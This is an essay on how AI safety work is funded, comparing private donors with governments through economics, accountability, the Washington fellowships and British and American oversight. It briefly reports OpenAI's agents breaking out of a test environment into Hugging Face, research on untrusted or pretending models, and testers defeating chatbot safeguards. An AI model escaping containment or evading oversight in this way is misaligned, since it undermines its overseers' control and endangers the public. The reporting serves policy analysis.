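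On Jones's baseline assumptions, a private donor has no economic reason to pay for safety. A gift of $1.6 billion would lower the risk by about 0.00002 percentage points, which a donor with a V of $100 billion would value at roughly $19,000. The economic case for one rich donor therefore requires a large risk, an inactive government, and some cost-effective safety work that nobody has yet paid for.

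Jones draws on the pandemic, when people gave up output for safety, and slowing down AI would also mean giving up output. Safety research is much cheaper, and a single good result can spread to every developer. One smooth curve probably cannot describe both slowing AI and funding research.

Readers of Lee's letter doubted that there was even research to fund. One asked what the money would be spent on, and said that only concrete plans translate into a budget. Lee replied by comparing the situation to that of an army whose enemies have built drone swarms that no known defence can stop. Such an army would try everything rather than cut its budget because its experts disagreed, Lee argued, and if there were an even chance that money helps at all, the spending would keep at least half its expected value. This is a good argument for funding exploratory research, but it does not show that the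 field could absorb 1 percent of GDP. A donor can afford exploration on about the scale of a few research groups.

### When the state starts to pay

Suppose the government in the worked example now begins to spend. The donor wants total spending of $1.6 billion and does not mind who supplies it. If the state spends $1 billion, the donor gives $600 million. If the state spends $1.6 billion, the donor gives nothing and the risk is still 1 percent. Economists call this crowding out, because public money has only replaced the donor's gift. Only public spending above $1.6 billion lowers the risk further, and a public budget of $3 billion would bring it to about 0.25 percent.

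*Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), a set of notes on public economics, derives the same result for households that pay a tax and receive a subsidy for their gifts. As long as private and public provision coexist, public provision does not change the total. The best-known treatment, *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986), shows that a small transfer of wealth between contributors also leaves the total unchanged, because the person who gains wealth increases their giving by exactly as much as the other person reduces theirs.

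That result holds only if the money moves among people who already contribute and all of them go on contributing, as Faias, Moreno‐García and Myles (2020) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the work that followed. Nearly all taxpayers give nothing to AI safety. If the state taxes them to fund research, it relieves the donor of a cost, and a donor who feels richer may put part of the saving back into safety. The worked example leaves this out because it holds V fixed.

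Donors may also enjoy giving itself. In *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, Andreoni (1990) called complete crowding out, where each public dollar displaces a dollar of gifts, an extreme and implausible prediction. He showed that it no longer holds once people get some satisfaction from the act of giving. A donor who wants to be the founder of an institute will not see a government grant as a substitute for their own gift. Barbieri and Malueg found that when contributors have private information, a dollar of public money can displace a dollar of gifts, less than a dollar, or more.

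There is little sign so far that government spending on AI safety crowds out private donations. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the foundation's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Several governments were setting up AI safety bodies in those years. This is weak evidence, because the foundation had also come to think that transformative AI might arrive soon, which would raise its spending target whatever governments did. Donors have also directly funded public programmes. According to Manifund, the British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million whose backers include private foundations, Anthropic and OpenAI.

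A government that worries about crowding out can match gifts instead of making separate grants. If it adds a dollar from general taxation for every dollar the donor gives, safety costs the donor half as much. In the worked example, total spending rises to $2.3 billion, with each side paying about $1.15 billion, and the risk falls to 0.5 percent. The government's share would have added nothing to total spending if it had been spent separately. Faias and colleagues report a related theoretical result, that small matching grants always leave everyone better off if everyone already contributes.

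Private giving can also crowd out government spending. A government that wants total spending to reach $6.9 billion can subtract the donor's $1.6 billion from its own contribution without harm. The danger is that ministers may see well-funded institutes at work and conclude that somebody has already dealt with the problem.

### What donors can do that governments find hard

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, bases the practical case mostly on speed. He told Semafor that paying for safeguards suits philanthropy because "it's not something where government is going to move as fast", according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. As evidence, TNW points to Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient Giving helped to start. In November 2025 the foundation gave Redwood about $36 million to work on controlling AI systems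 that their developers do not trust and catching models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. The following July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI called in two outside groups, including Redwood, whose chief scientist spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two researchers from METR, an evaluation group.

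Those investigators were available because a donor had paid for their speciality before there was an incident to investigate. Nobody could have trained them in July. But OpenAI still had to invite them onto the premises, and no grant could have got them in without that invitation.

Donors can act quickly, though they don't always. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which exists to fill urgent gaps, has made more than 150 grants since September 2023 with about one full-time member of staff. But Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its main 2026 round in April and published its recommendations on 30 September, a wait that would be normal for a government agency. To avoid such delays, it gives about 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each to approve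 grants between rounds.

Donors can also fund ideas that officials would struggle to defend in public. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, counts the welfare of AI systems among its priorities. A minister who spent public money studying whether software can suffer would have to justify it to people waiting for hospital treatment. Software may not be able to suffer, but the question costs little to study, and the consequences are very large if it can.

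After an election, a new government can also close a programme or change its purpose, whereas a donor can promise a research group several years of money and keep the promise. Berger added that the American and British safety institutes have had trouble keeping their staff. But the main democratic objection to donors is that they don't answer to voters. The collapse of FTX also showed that a private fortune can disappear more quickly than a government ministry.

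Independence from the companies is harder to secure. Coefficient Giving now invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to avoid holding a stake in firms its policy work might affect. The Astralis Foundation, based in Britain and Sweden, refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. Such rules are worth having because companies choose what to study partly by how it benefits them.

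In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for gaps in companies' safety research by sorting 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-nine percent were about making better use of human feedback in training, and 24 percent were about interpreting what happens inside a model. Both can improve a product or a company's reputation. One paper created a deliberately deceptive model to test remedies on it, two tried to design systems that are safe from the start, and none examined the dangers of many AI systems interacting. The researchers expected companies' incentives to work on these three subjects to grow little, and suggested that progress might be slow without outside money.

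The count excludes work the companies did not publish, and it is now more than two years old. It includes no company papers on controlling untrusted AI systems. Redwood used donors' money to study that subject and OpenAI later needed help with it, so in this case at least, donors had funded something the companies turned out to want.

### The unilateralist's curse

A donor who can act without permission can also make a mistake without anybody stopping it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this gets worse as the number of independent actors grows, even if all of them want only the common good. Suppose that a project would do more harm than good, and that each of N donors has a probability p of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. It goes ahead if a single one of them makes that mistake, and the chance of this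 is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten donors each independently have a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to fund a harmful project, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of them will fund it.

The same thing happens in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many others could have done so but had not. The founding of OpenAI was similar, since a few rich people could start a new competitor whatever anyone else thought. People still disagree about whether they were wrong to do it.

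Donors can reduce this risk by sharing what they know before deciding, or by applying a stricter standard to projects that others could have funded but did not. Failing that, they can defer to a law, an institution or a vote. In the example above, requiring two donors to agree lowers the chance of funding the harmful project from 65 percent to 26 percent. Requiring six of the ten lowers it to about one in 7,000. Biologists deferred to one another in this way in 1974, when they halted recombinant DNA research until they could agree on safety guidelines at a conference the following year.

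The arithmetic that counts against independent donors is also the best argument for them. If a good idea looks so strange that each donor has only a 10 percent chance of seeing its merit, at least one of ten independent donors will fund it 65 percent of the time. A majority vote among the ten would fund it about once in 7,000 times, and a single government agency with the same judgement would fund it one time in ten. Any system that gives odd ideas this better chance also makes it more likely that someone will fund a bad one.

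Bostrom and colleagues raise the historical version of this objection themselves. Much of what people now call progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries wanted to stop. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of the people with access to them presumably thought he should not. They reply that such successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, which the curse happened to offset. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online response, says more bluntly that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting.

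How much a donor should worry about a mistaken grant depends on whom it would harm. If a donor funds a theory of machine minds that leads nowhere, the donor loses some money, and the delay from seeking a second opinion might outweigh the benefit. But a new AI company, or a published method for getting round safeguards, can hurt people who had no part in the decision, and the harm may be impossible to undo. Donors ought to consult one another before funding work of this second kind.

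The Survival and Flourishing Fund moved in this direction in 2026, when it invited nine outside organisations to advise on 30 to 35 proposals whose balance of good and harm was in dispute. Their advice is not binding, so the panel shares information without taking away anyone's power to act alone. Donors who rely on the same few advisers, as many did before 2022, get cruder protection. Because their errors coincide, the chance that at least one of them backs a bad project falls from 65 percent towards 10 percent, but the chance that any of them backs a good project that looks odd also falls.

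### Safety work that speeds up AI

A successful safety grant may also do harm, because the research it funds can make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, but it also made models much better at doing what users ask. Delaney and colleagues conclude that there is no clear boundary between safety research and capabilities research.

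In the worked example, suppose that faster development cancels half of what each dollar of safety work achieves. Then k is effectively $2 billion. The donor spends slightly more, $1.8 billion, and the remaining risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent. If faster development cancelled the whole benefit, the donor should spend nothing, and if it cancelled more than that, the research would do net harm.

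Lee replies that the leak hardly matters because AI development is so much larger than alignment research. When the letter appeared, alignment research received $100 million to $200 million a year and AI development at least $200 billion. An extra $1 billion for each would have multiplied alignment funding by five or ten and raised development spending by half a percent at most. The argument has lost some force as safety budgets have grown, since another $1 billion would now increase what Manifund's 13 funders expect to give in 2026 by only about half. A more serious weakness is that it measures the leak in dollars, although ideas do not spread in proportion to what they cost. A cheap safety project can produce a technique that every company adopts because it helps sell their products.

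Donors can reduce this risk by choosing subjects with little commercial use, such as the three that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect. Companies have little reason to use such work to make their products faster or more useful. For the same reason, they may not use it to make their products safer, and a donor cannot force them to do so or stop them from racing one another.

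## To whom a donor answers

Nobody can force a donor to do much. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, starts from this point in *Just Giving* (Princeton University Press, 2018) and makes the argument more briefly in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. A company fails if nobody buys its products, and voters can remove officials whose spending they dislike, but a foundation has no customers and faces no voters. Most people who deal with it want a grant, so they rarely tell it that it is wrong. The education historian Diane Ravitch, who disliked the Gates Foundation's plans for schools, called Bill Gates the nation's unelected school superintendent.

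American law requires little of foundations in return. A foundation must pay out 5 percent of its assets each year and file a tax form with some basic data. It need not publish a strategy, evaluate its grants or report how its trustees reach decisions, and it can last forever with the founder's descendants in charge. Americans once found this alarming. In 1911 John D. Rockefeller's advisers offered Congress a 100-year limit on the life of his proposed foundation. Five years later Louis Brandeis, soon to join the Supreme Court, told a Senate committee that the foundation was "inconsistent with our democratic aspirations".

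Abolishing foundations would not solve this. Larry Kramer, then the new president of the Hewlett Foundation, objected in Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint* that the issue is wealth, not foundations as such. A billionaire who gives directly, or through an ordinary company, discloses even less than a foundation does. Reich himself notes that Mark Zuckerberg and Pierre Omidyar set up companies for their giving at least partly to avoid the disclosure rules.

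### What the public pays towards a private gift

The economist Christopher Coyne told Reich that setting up a foundation is a kind of consumption: some people like fancy cars, and others like creating public goods. Reich replied in Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy* that anyone who believes this should call for ending the tax incentives for giving and for charging donors sales tax, as car buyers are charged. Taxpayers cover part of every deductible gift, so the money is not only the donor's.

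Taxpayers can bear more than half the cost of a gift of shares that have risen in value. Suppose a founder owns listed shares worth $100 million that originally cost almost nothing, and has another $400 million of income this year, taxed at the top rate. If the founder sells the shares, the founder owes federal tax of 23.8 percent of the gain. If the founder gives them to a public charity, nobody pays tax on the gain, and the founder can also deduct the shares' full market value from taxable income, up to 30 percent of that income. Since the start of 2026, donors can deduct only the part of their gifts that exceeds 0.5 percent of their income, which is $2 million here, and each dollar deducted saves the richest taxpayers at most 35 cents.

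| | Sell and keep the money | Give the shares away |
|---|---|---|
| Charity receives | 0 | $100 million |
| Tax on the gain | $23.8 million | 0 |
| Tax saved by the deduction | 0 | $34.3 million |
| Founder ends up with | $76.2 million | $34.3 million |

The gift costs the founder $41.9 million and the Treasury $58.1 million. If the founder would otherwise have kept the shares until death, the Treasury gives up only the $34.3 million, because heirs owe no income tax on a gain made before they inherit. The deduction is worth only about 19 cents on the dollar to someone whose other income consists of capital gains.

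In Reich's own example, which used 2017 tax rates, a median earner who gave $1,000 to a food bank saved at most $150 in tax, while someone in the top bracket saved $390. Most people with ordinary incomes saved nothing, because they took the standard deduction. Congress has since narrowed this gap a little by letting people who take the standard deduction deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts a year. On a modest salary, deducting the full $1,000 saves about $120, or 12 percent of the gift, compared with 58 percent for the founder. Reich would give everyone the same tax credit, perhaps 25 percent of any gift up to an annual cap. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Plutocrats or Pluralists?*, a review from the donors' side, predicts that ending the deduction would devastate charitable giving.

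Tax rules also give founders and employees of private AI companies a reason to donate through donor-advised funds, which are less transparent than private foundations. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants. Donors who put unlisted shares into one can deduct the full appraised value, whereas they can generally deduct only the original cost if they give the shares to a private foundation. The account has no minimum annual payout, and the charity's public filings do not show whose account a grant came from.

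### Useful gifts that leave people with less say

Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist at Ohio State University, accepts that donors often mean well and do a lot of good. In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (University of Chicago Press, 2022), she argues that a gift can improve someone's life and still wrong them. In an interview (Prindle Institute for Ethics, *Emma Saunders-Hastings*, 2022), she explained that some gifts do this by letting a donor decide what citizens should decide together, and others by creating an expectation that the recipient will do what the donor thinks best.

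Her main example is again the Gates Foundation, which offered to help states apply for federal education money if they showed they shared its priorities for school reform. The states' priorities thus came partly from a donor who could set conditions on help they needed, even though nobody took a bribe and the officials wanted more money for their schools. A thousand small donors could hardly have done this, since none of them could have negotiated terms or checked later that the states kept to them.

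The complaint that donors are unaccountable applies to AI safety more than the complaint that they are paternalistic. Researchers usually apply for grants to do work they already wanted to do, so the relationship is not very paternalistic. But a few households pay for work that affects everyone, and the public never chose their view of which dangers matter most.

A donor could answer that there was no public decision to displace, because no American agency had a programme for the safety of very advanced AI in 2015, whereas a school district has an elected board. Saunders-Hastings worries that foreign aid can stop democratic accountability from forming, and that worry partly answers the donor. If donors supply the researchers, evaluators and policy experts, a government may never develop its own. That is a reason for public agencies to take over the work as they become able to, but it would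 have been a poor reason to leave it undone in 2015.

### The case for letting donors experiment

Reich himself gives the strongest defence of foundations, and it rests on the same freedom he criticises. Officials lose votes when they waste public money on failed experiments, and companies have to show investors results. A foundation answers to neither voters nor investors, so it can try something risky and wait decades to see whether it works. If it does, the public can decide whether to adopt it. Between 1911 and 1917, Andrew Carnegie helped to create more than 1,500 public libraries, on condition that each town contribute some of its own money every year. After he stopped, people liked the libraries enough to want their towns to pay for them in full.

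Kramer's view that public scrutiny already keeps foundations in check is a problem for this defence, because Reich thinks a foundation that worries about its reputation will avoid the experiments that justify its existence. Reich also argues that foundations can do this work at lower cost to the public than a government can, since most of their money is private. That is true of many gifts, but in the example above most of the money came from the Treasury.

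Redwood's research on controlling AI systems fits Reich's defence well, since a failure would have wasted only money and some researchers' time. The 2023 programme in which the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy jointly funded safety research looks even more like Carnegie's libraries, because a public agency took up a subject that donors had supported first.

Reich's argument for donor-funded experiments does not fit the founding of a frontier AI company. He assumes that a failed experiment ends and provides a lesson. The donors who founded OpenAI could not have undone their experiment by withdrawing their money, because investors were ready to replace them. No public body decided whether a new competitor was a good idea.

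His defence also assumes that the public will have time to decide. Reich has decades in mind, and Saunders-Hastings shares his interest in long experiments. But Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive soon, and Berger defends private funding for its speed. If both are right, the public may get its say only after the important choices are made.

On the narrow definition of safety research, private donors outspent governments for most of 2014 to 2022, so there was no much larger public programme to correct their mistakes. The foundations Reich discusses, by contrast, are small beside the state. He is not much troubled by the size of the Gates Foundation, because its $3 billion a year is tiny next to the more than $600 billion that Americans spend on public schools.

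Policy advocacy is the hardest case for Reich's defence. He accepts it if the donor's ideas "win the approval of citizens and public officials". But if the donor also pays the officials' advisers, the officials' approval is weaker evidence of the ideas' merit. Journalists found such an arrangement in Washington in 2023.

### The Washington fellowships

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings in a Fortune newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was directing Congress's inquiry into AI regulation with three other senators, each of whom had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Another senator, Richard Blumenthal, who had recently helped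 to unveil a plan for licensing AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. This was legal because a 1970 law lets non-profits pay the salaries of people on loan to government.

The placements are well documented. The critics Politico quoted also feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards the long-term dangers of AI and away from rules that would bind the companies sooner. Lazzaro calls the operation covert influence but names no bill or clause that a fellow changed. Blumenthal's plan also gives this fear little support, since a licence is a rule that binds companies. It might still have suited OpenAI, which could afford to comply more easily than a small rival.

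There is better evidence that think tanks had an effect. Jason Matheny heads RAND, a research organisation that had taken Open Philanthropy grants for work on AI. He told an internal meeting that month that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming White House action. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes him and adds that he once sat on the advisory board of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowships. Think tanks exist to inform policy, and their leaders like to sound influential. Matheny's remark shows that officials used RAND's work, but not whether the donor had any say in what RAND concluded.

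Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who seemed to want particular policy outcomes. Fellows got about ten weeks of part-time training in how Washington works. They then looked for a host organisation that wanted them and agreed with it on the work they would do. One fellow helped run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks. Others studied technology infrastructure in Africa or checked AI tools for fairness. Zwetsloot added that people who have worked at an AI company are sometimes among its sharper critics.

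This is a good answer to the charge that Open Philanthropy gave the fellows orders, but a weaker one to Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who thinks it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest. A donor can influence an office without giving orders, by choosing the subject its fellows know about. Open Philanthropy had started the fellowship to bring in people who knew about AI and biotechnology, and an office short of staff will probably take an expert it doesn't have to pay. A fellow who specialized in nuclear waste or rural hospitals would have raised different questions with the same senator.

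The sums were small by Washington standards. Open Philanthropy records a grant of $2,869,940 for the 2022 fellowships, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying that year. However, fellows work inside the offices where lobbyists have to request meetings.

Reich suspected that Ravitch would have praised the large foundations if they had backed the school reforms she favoured. People who share Open Philanthropy's worries about AI can test their own views in a similar way, by imagining that a donor opposed to all AI regulation had paid for the same fellows in the same offices. If they would object to that, they should also object to some of what Open Philanthropy funds. Offices could answer much of this objection by telling the public which advisers an outside donor pays for.

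### Donors who own AI shares

Open Philanthropy's critics also pointed to its ties with OpenAI, which was a charity when Open Philanthropy funded it in 2017. A donor who owns shares in an AI company has a more direct conflict. Suppose the donor gives $50 million a year to safety work and holds $1 billion of shares. A rule that cut their value by 10 percent would cost the donor $100 million, twice the yearly gift. The donor may support the rule anyway, and Tallinn, with far more at stake, has called for a moratorium. But the public cannot know a donor's motives, and donors can hardly notice some of their own reasons for favouring one rule over another.

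A promise to give the shares away removes only part of the conflict. If those shares will fund a foundation, a rule that lowers their price also shrinks the foundation's budget, which gives its grantees a reason to dislike the rule. Coefficient Giving largely avoids this by passing such shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which has no role in AI policy.

People who argue for caution about regulation have conflicts of interest too. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) looked at an article by 17 researchers who wanted strong evidence before lawmakers adopted any hard-to-reverse policy. Five of the 17 had business affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. A note later added to the article acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not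 list them. These affiliations don't make the argument wrong, but a senator reading the article could not have known to ask about them.

### Few funders and careful grantees

When one donor supplies most of the money in a field, its dislikes can matter as much as its plans. In late 2024 an Open Philanthropy official who posts online as lukeprog confirmed that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy work. Open Philanthropy still recommended such projects to other donors. He said that millions of dollars were available for them and that, in his experience, good proposals were scarcer than money. A critic in the same discussion replied that people do not develop proposals they expect the main funder to refuse. Both could be right, in which case a count of rejected applications would miss the proposals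 that were never written.

The two also disagreed about Good Ventures' share of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. The critic put it at about 95 percent across all causes. lukeprog rejected that figure and said it was wrong for his own team, which worked on AI governance and policy.

The critic's best guess was that criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz in public made a grant less likely. lukeprog later posted examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticising frontier AI companies, though a few turned out to involve people it had not funded. The list is fair evidence that grantees felt free to criticise OpenAI or Anthropic, but little evidence that they felt free to criticise their own funders, which was what worried the critic. Nobody in the exchange named a grantee who had lost money for speaking out, but a grantee who kept quiet to keep a grant would leave no evidence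 of it.

Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher who replied to Reich, raised the related danger that funders take part in their grantees' decisions, sometimes from a seat on the board. Reich agreed that foundations should change their own rules to discourage this. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came with such a seat, which Karnofsky held. The seat gave a donor some power to check a frontier company, so an arrangement that threatens a small research group's independence may be useful at a large developer.

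Money can also affect what the public gets to read. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes ten years of checking AI systems in Latin America, Africa and Asia. Funding conditions sometimes kept the auditors from using a consistent method. Of three full audits, two were never published. One of those two found that a government system that scored 3.9 million children for risk mostly detected poverty in practice. The auditors delivered that report in March 2020 and described its findings six years later without naming the country.

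### Remedies, tried and untried

Donors have gone furthest with disclosure, but it can still miss a lot of money. Open Philanthropy published the fellowship grant to the dollar, and Tallinn publishes yearly totals. Tax filings collected by Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* list about $30 million in grants to Horizon, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures. Another $17.4 million came through three charities that mainly manage donor-advised funds, so the filings do not identify who gave it. Some of it may also have come from Moskovitz and Tuna. Congress could require any group that places staff in government to name its original donors.

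Several funders have used independent panels, including the Future of Life Institute in 2015 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. These bring in other opinions, though the funder usually picks the panel and can ignore its advice. In Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, Saunders-Hastings went much further, proposing that the government cut the tax incentives for foundations and put the money into an open contest. Anyone could propose a project, and a jury or a lottery would choose the winners. Reich thought the National Science Foundation already does this, but that agency relies on specialists, who in a field as small as AI safety may have worked for the same few donors. A jury of people from outside the field would avoid this problem, but no large AI safety funder appears to have tried one.

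Saunders-Hastings would also limit the tax deduction to gifts with no conditions attached. That would reduce donors' control over grantees, but it would also discourage some useful conditions, such as the Future of Life Institute's ban on spending its grants to make AI more capable. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to impose more conditions. They argue that in countries where no regulator requires an independent check on an AI system, whoever pays for the system should require one. A sensible compromise might allow conditions on safety and guarantee the grantee's right to publish.

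A blind trust, in which a trustee manages assets without consulting the owner, does little at first for someone with a large stake in one company, because the owner knows the trust holds those shares until the trustee sells them. Selling the shares, or giving them to an unrelated charity, works better.

Pooled funds, which are common in AI safety, make it harder for a donor to reward or punish a particular grantee, though less so if one donor supplies most of the money. A grantee can protect itself more directly by limiting how much it takes from any one donor. The Alignment Research Center temporarily avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest, and Horizon planned from the start to find several funders.

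Reich would limit a foundation's life to about a century, and the Gates Foundation has chosen to spend all its money and close. A century-long limit would do almost nothing about AI, because the decisions that worry people may come within a few years. A very short limit has drawbacks too, as grantees of the FTX Future Fund found when their money suddenly stopped.

Both the United States and Britain have tried public co-funding. It gives a say to officials whom voters can indirectly remove, and it lets a government learn a subject while sharing the cost. The risk, which Saunders-Hastings saw in the Gates grants, is that officials adopt the donor's priorities to get the donor's money. An agency can reduce that risk by writing the call for proposals before it looks for partners.

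None of these remedies would give senators advisers who aren't funded by donors. Zwetsloot agrees that fellowships are not a long-term solution, and says government needs permanent staff with this expertise. At the $105,000 a year that most Horizon fellows earned, salaries for 15 advisers would cost about $1.6 million a year. The tax relief on the founder's $100 million gift would cover those salaries for more than 35 years.

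## From 2023: governments begin to oversee frontier AI

Much of the case for regulating frontier AI depends on governments' power to fine companies. A private donor can pay for a senator's adviser but does not have that power. A simple game between two companies illustrates the difference.

### A race between two companies

Each company chooses to be careful or to go fast. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3. If both go fast, neither gains a lead and both sell riskier products, so each gets 2. A company that goes fast alone takes most of the market and gets 4, while its careful rival gets 1. The table shows one company's payoff, first with no outside interference and then with a fine or a gift.

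| This company's choice | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 1 |
| Fast | 4 | 2 |
| Fast, with a fine of 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Careful, with a gift of 1.1 | 4.1 | 2.1 |

Without a fine or a gift, each company gets 1 more by going fast, whatever its rival does. So both go fast and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. This is the problem Musk described to the governors in 2017, when he asked for rules that would slow every team at once. A fine of 2 for going fast makes being careful the better choice in both columns, so both companies are careful and neither pays the fine.

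A donor can get the same result only by paying each company more than 1 unit. At 1.1 units each, the donor pays 2.2 units every round for as long as the race lasts. If one unit is worth $10 billion, that is $22 billion a round, more than Tallinn's entire reported stake in Anthropic. The state has to pay for inspectors, but the fine costs it nothing if it works.

A company will also consider its chances of being caught. The expected fine must exceed the 1 it gains by going fast, so a fine of 2 deters it only if it expects a chance above one in two of having to pay. With a fine of 20, a chance slightly above one in 20 is enough.

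Two companies that expect to compete for years might stay careful without any law. A company that goes fast first gains 1 immediately, but if its rival responds by going fast too, it loses 1 in every later round. This restraint fails if an early lead could decide the contest, or if neither company can see what the other is doing. It also gets harder to maintain as more companies join. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) thought self-regulation was very unlikely to be enough, partly because they expected more companies and stronger competition.

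The game includes only the companies' payoffs. If going fast also endangers other people, the case for a fine is stronger. But someone who expects AI to cure diseases soon would say that delay harms the public too, and would want to know how many more patients would die if caution delayed those cures by a year. The game shows how a government could stop a race, but not whether it should.

### Information and a mandate

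A government must find out which companies are careless before it can fine them. Anderljung and Korinek complained that the United States had more public oversight of the construction of an apartment building than of a frontier model. For the riskiest models, they suggested a "safety case", in which the developer must use evidence to convince a regulator that the risks are acceptable. They put the burden of proof on the company because it knows far more about its model than any official does.

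One round of tests before release would not be enough. Anderljung and Korinek point out that researchers had wide access to GPT-3 for nine months before they discovered that it solved problems better when told to think step by step. A regulator that approved GPT-3 on its first day would have assessed a less capable system than the one people were using a year later. Governments can require companies to keep testing and reporting, which donors can only request.

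Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and experts disagree even on how large the risk is. Hadfield notes that the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio think governments should act immediately against a threat to humanity, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, finds such fears ridiculous. Better tests might narrow that dispute, but a country would still have to decide how much danger to accept in return for cheaper medicine. Hadfield describes a "democratic deficit" in which companies and industry standards bodies settle such questions with little government input. Legislators may know less about AI than the companies do, but they have a better claim to make this choice because voters can remove them.

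### Britain's institute

Britain began by hiring experts. In 2023 the government set up a taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* cited, among other reasons for the institute, the danger that AI could "concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few".

The institute started with £100 million, and by August 2025 it employed about 250 people, roughly 90 of them technical staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality. It tests leading models before release. The AI Security Institute says it also has more than £15 million for research grants. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes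 four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they attacked it with an algorithm they had built for the purpose.

But the institute cannot compel companies to act. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether it would get binding powers. The minister replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). That works for a hospital's diagnostic software, which already has a regulator, but less well for a general model that a criminal might use to attack the hospital.

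The weakness became obvious in June 2026, when a member said in a Lords debate, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch and that Anthropic had launched them anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models. By the day of the debate, an American order had already taken them offline, prompted by Amazon's findings rather than the institute's.

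Pressure to change this has grown since. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a regulator that could demand access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when they cause harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including no legal right to examine models, no compulsory incident reporting, no independent checks on companies' safety claims and no power to stop a dangerous system.

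One could argue for leaving the institute as it is, because a company may show a researcher a flaw that it would hide from an official who could fine it. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese work on powerful agents, but calls its path delicate. Parliament could keep companies cooperating with the institute by giving the enforcement powers to a separate body, although companies would presumably guess that the two bodies share information.

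### Washington, from one president to the next

The United States began in July 2023, when the White House got seven AI companies to commit to safety practices that no law required. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that used a Cold War law on defence production to make developers tell the government when they were training very large models. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations, more than any model had used by then. Developers above it also had to explain how they would prevent theft of the model and report the results of its safety tests.

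The order let officials demand information but gave them no new power to act on it. Anderljung and Korinek wrote that if the Commerce Department learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, it was not clear what, if anything, the government could do. Officials might have tried emergency powers or consumer protection law, which Congress had written for other purposes. The order also did not specify which tests a developer should run, as Hadfield notes, so a company could comply by reporting the results of weak tests.

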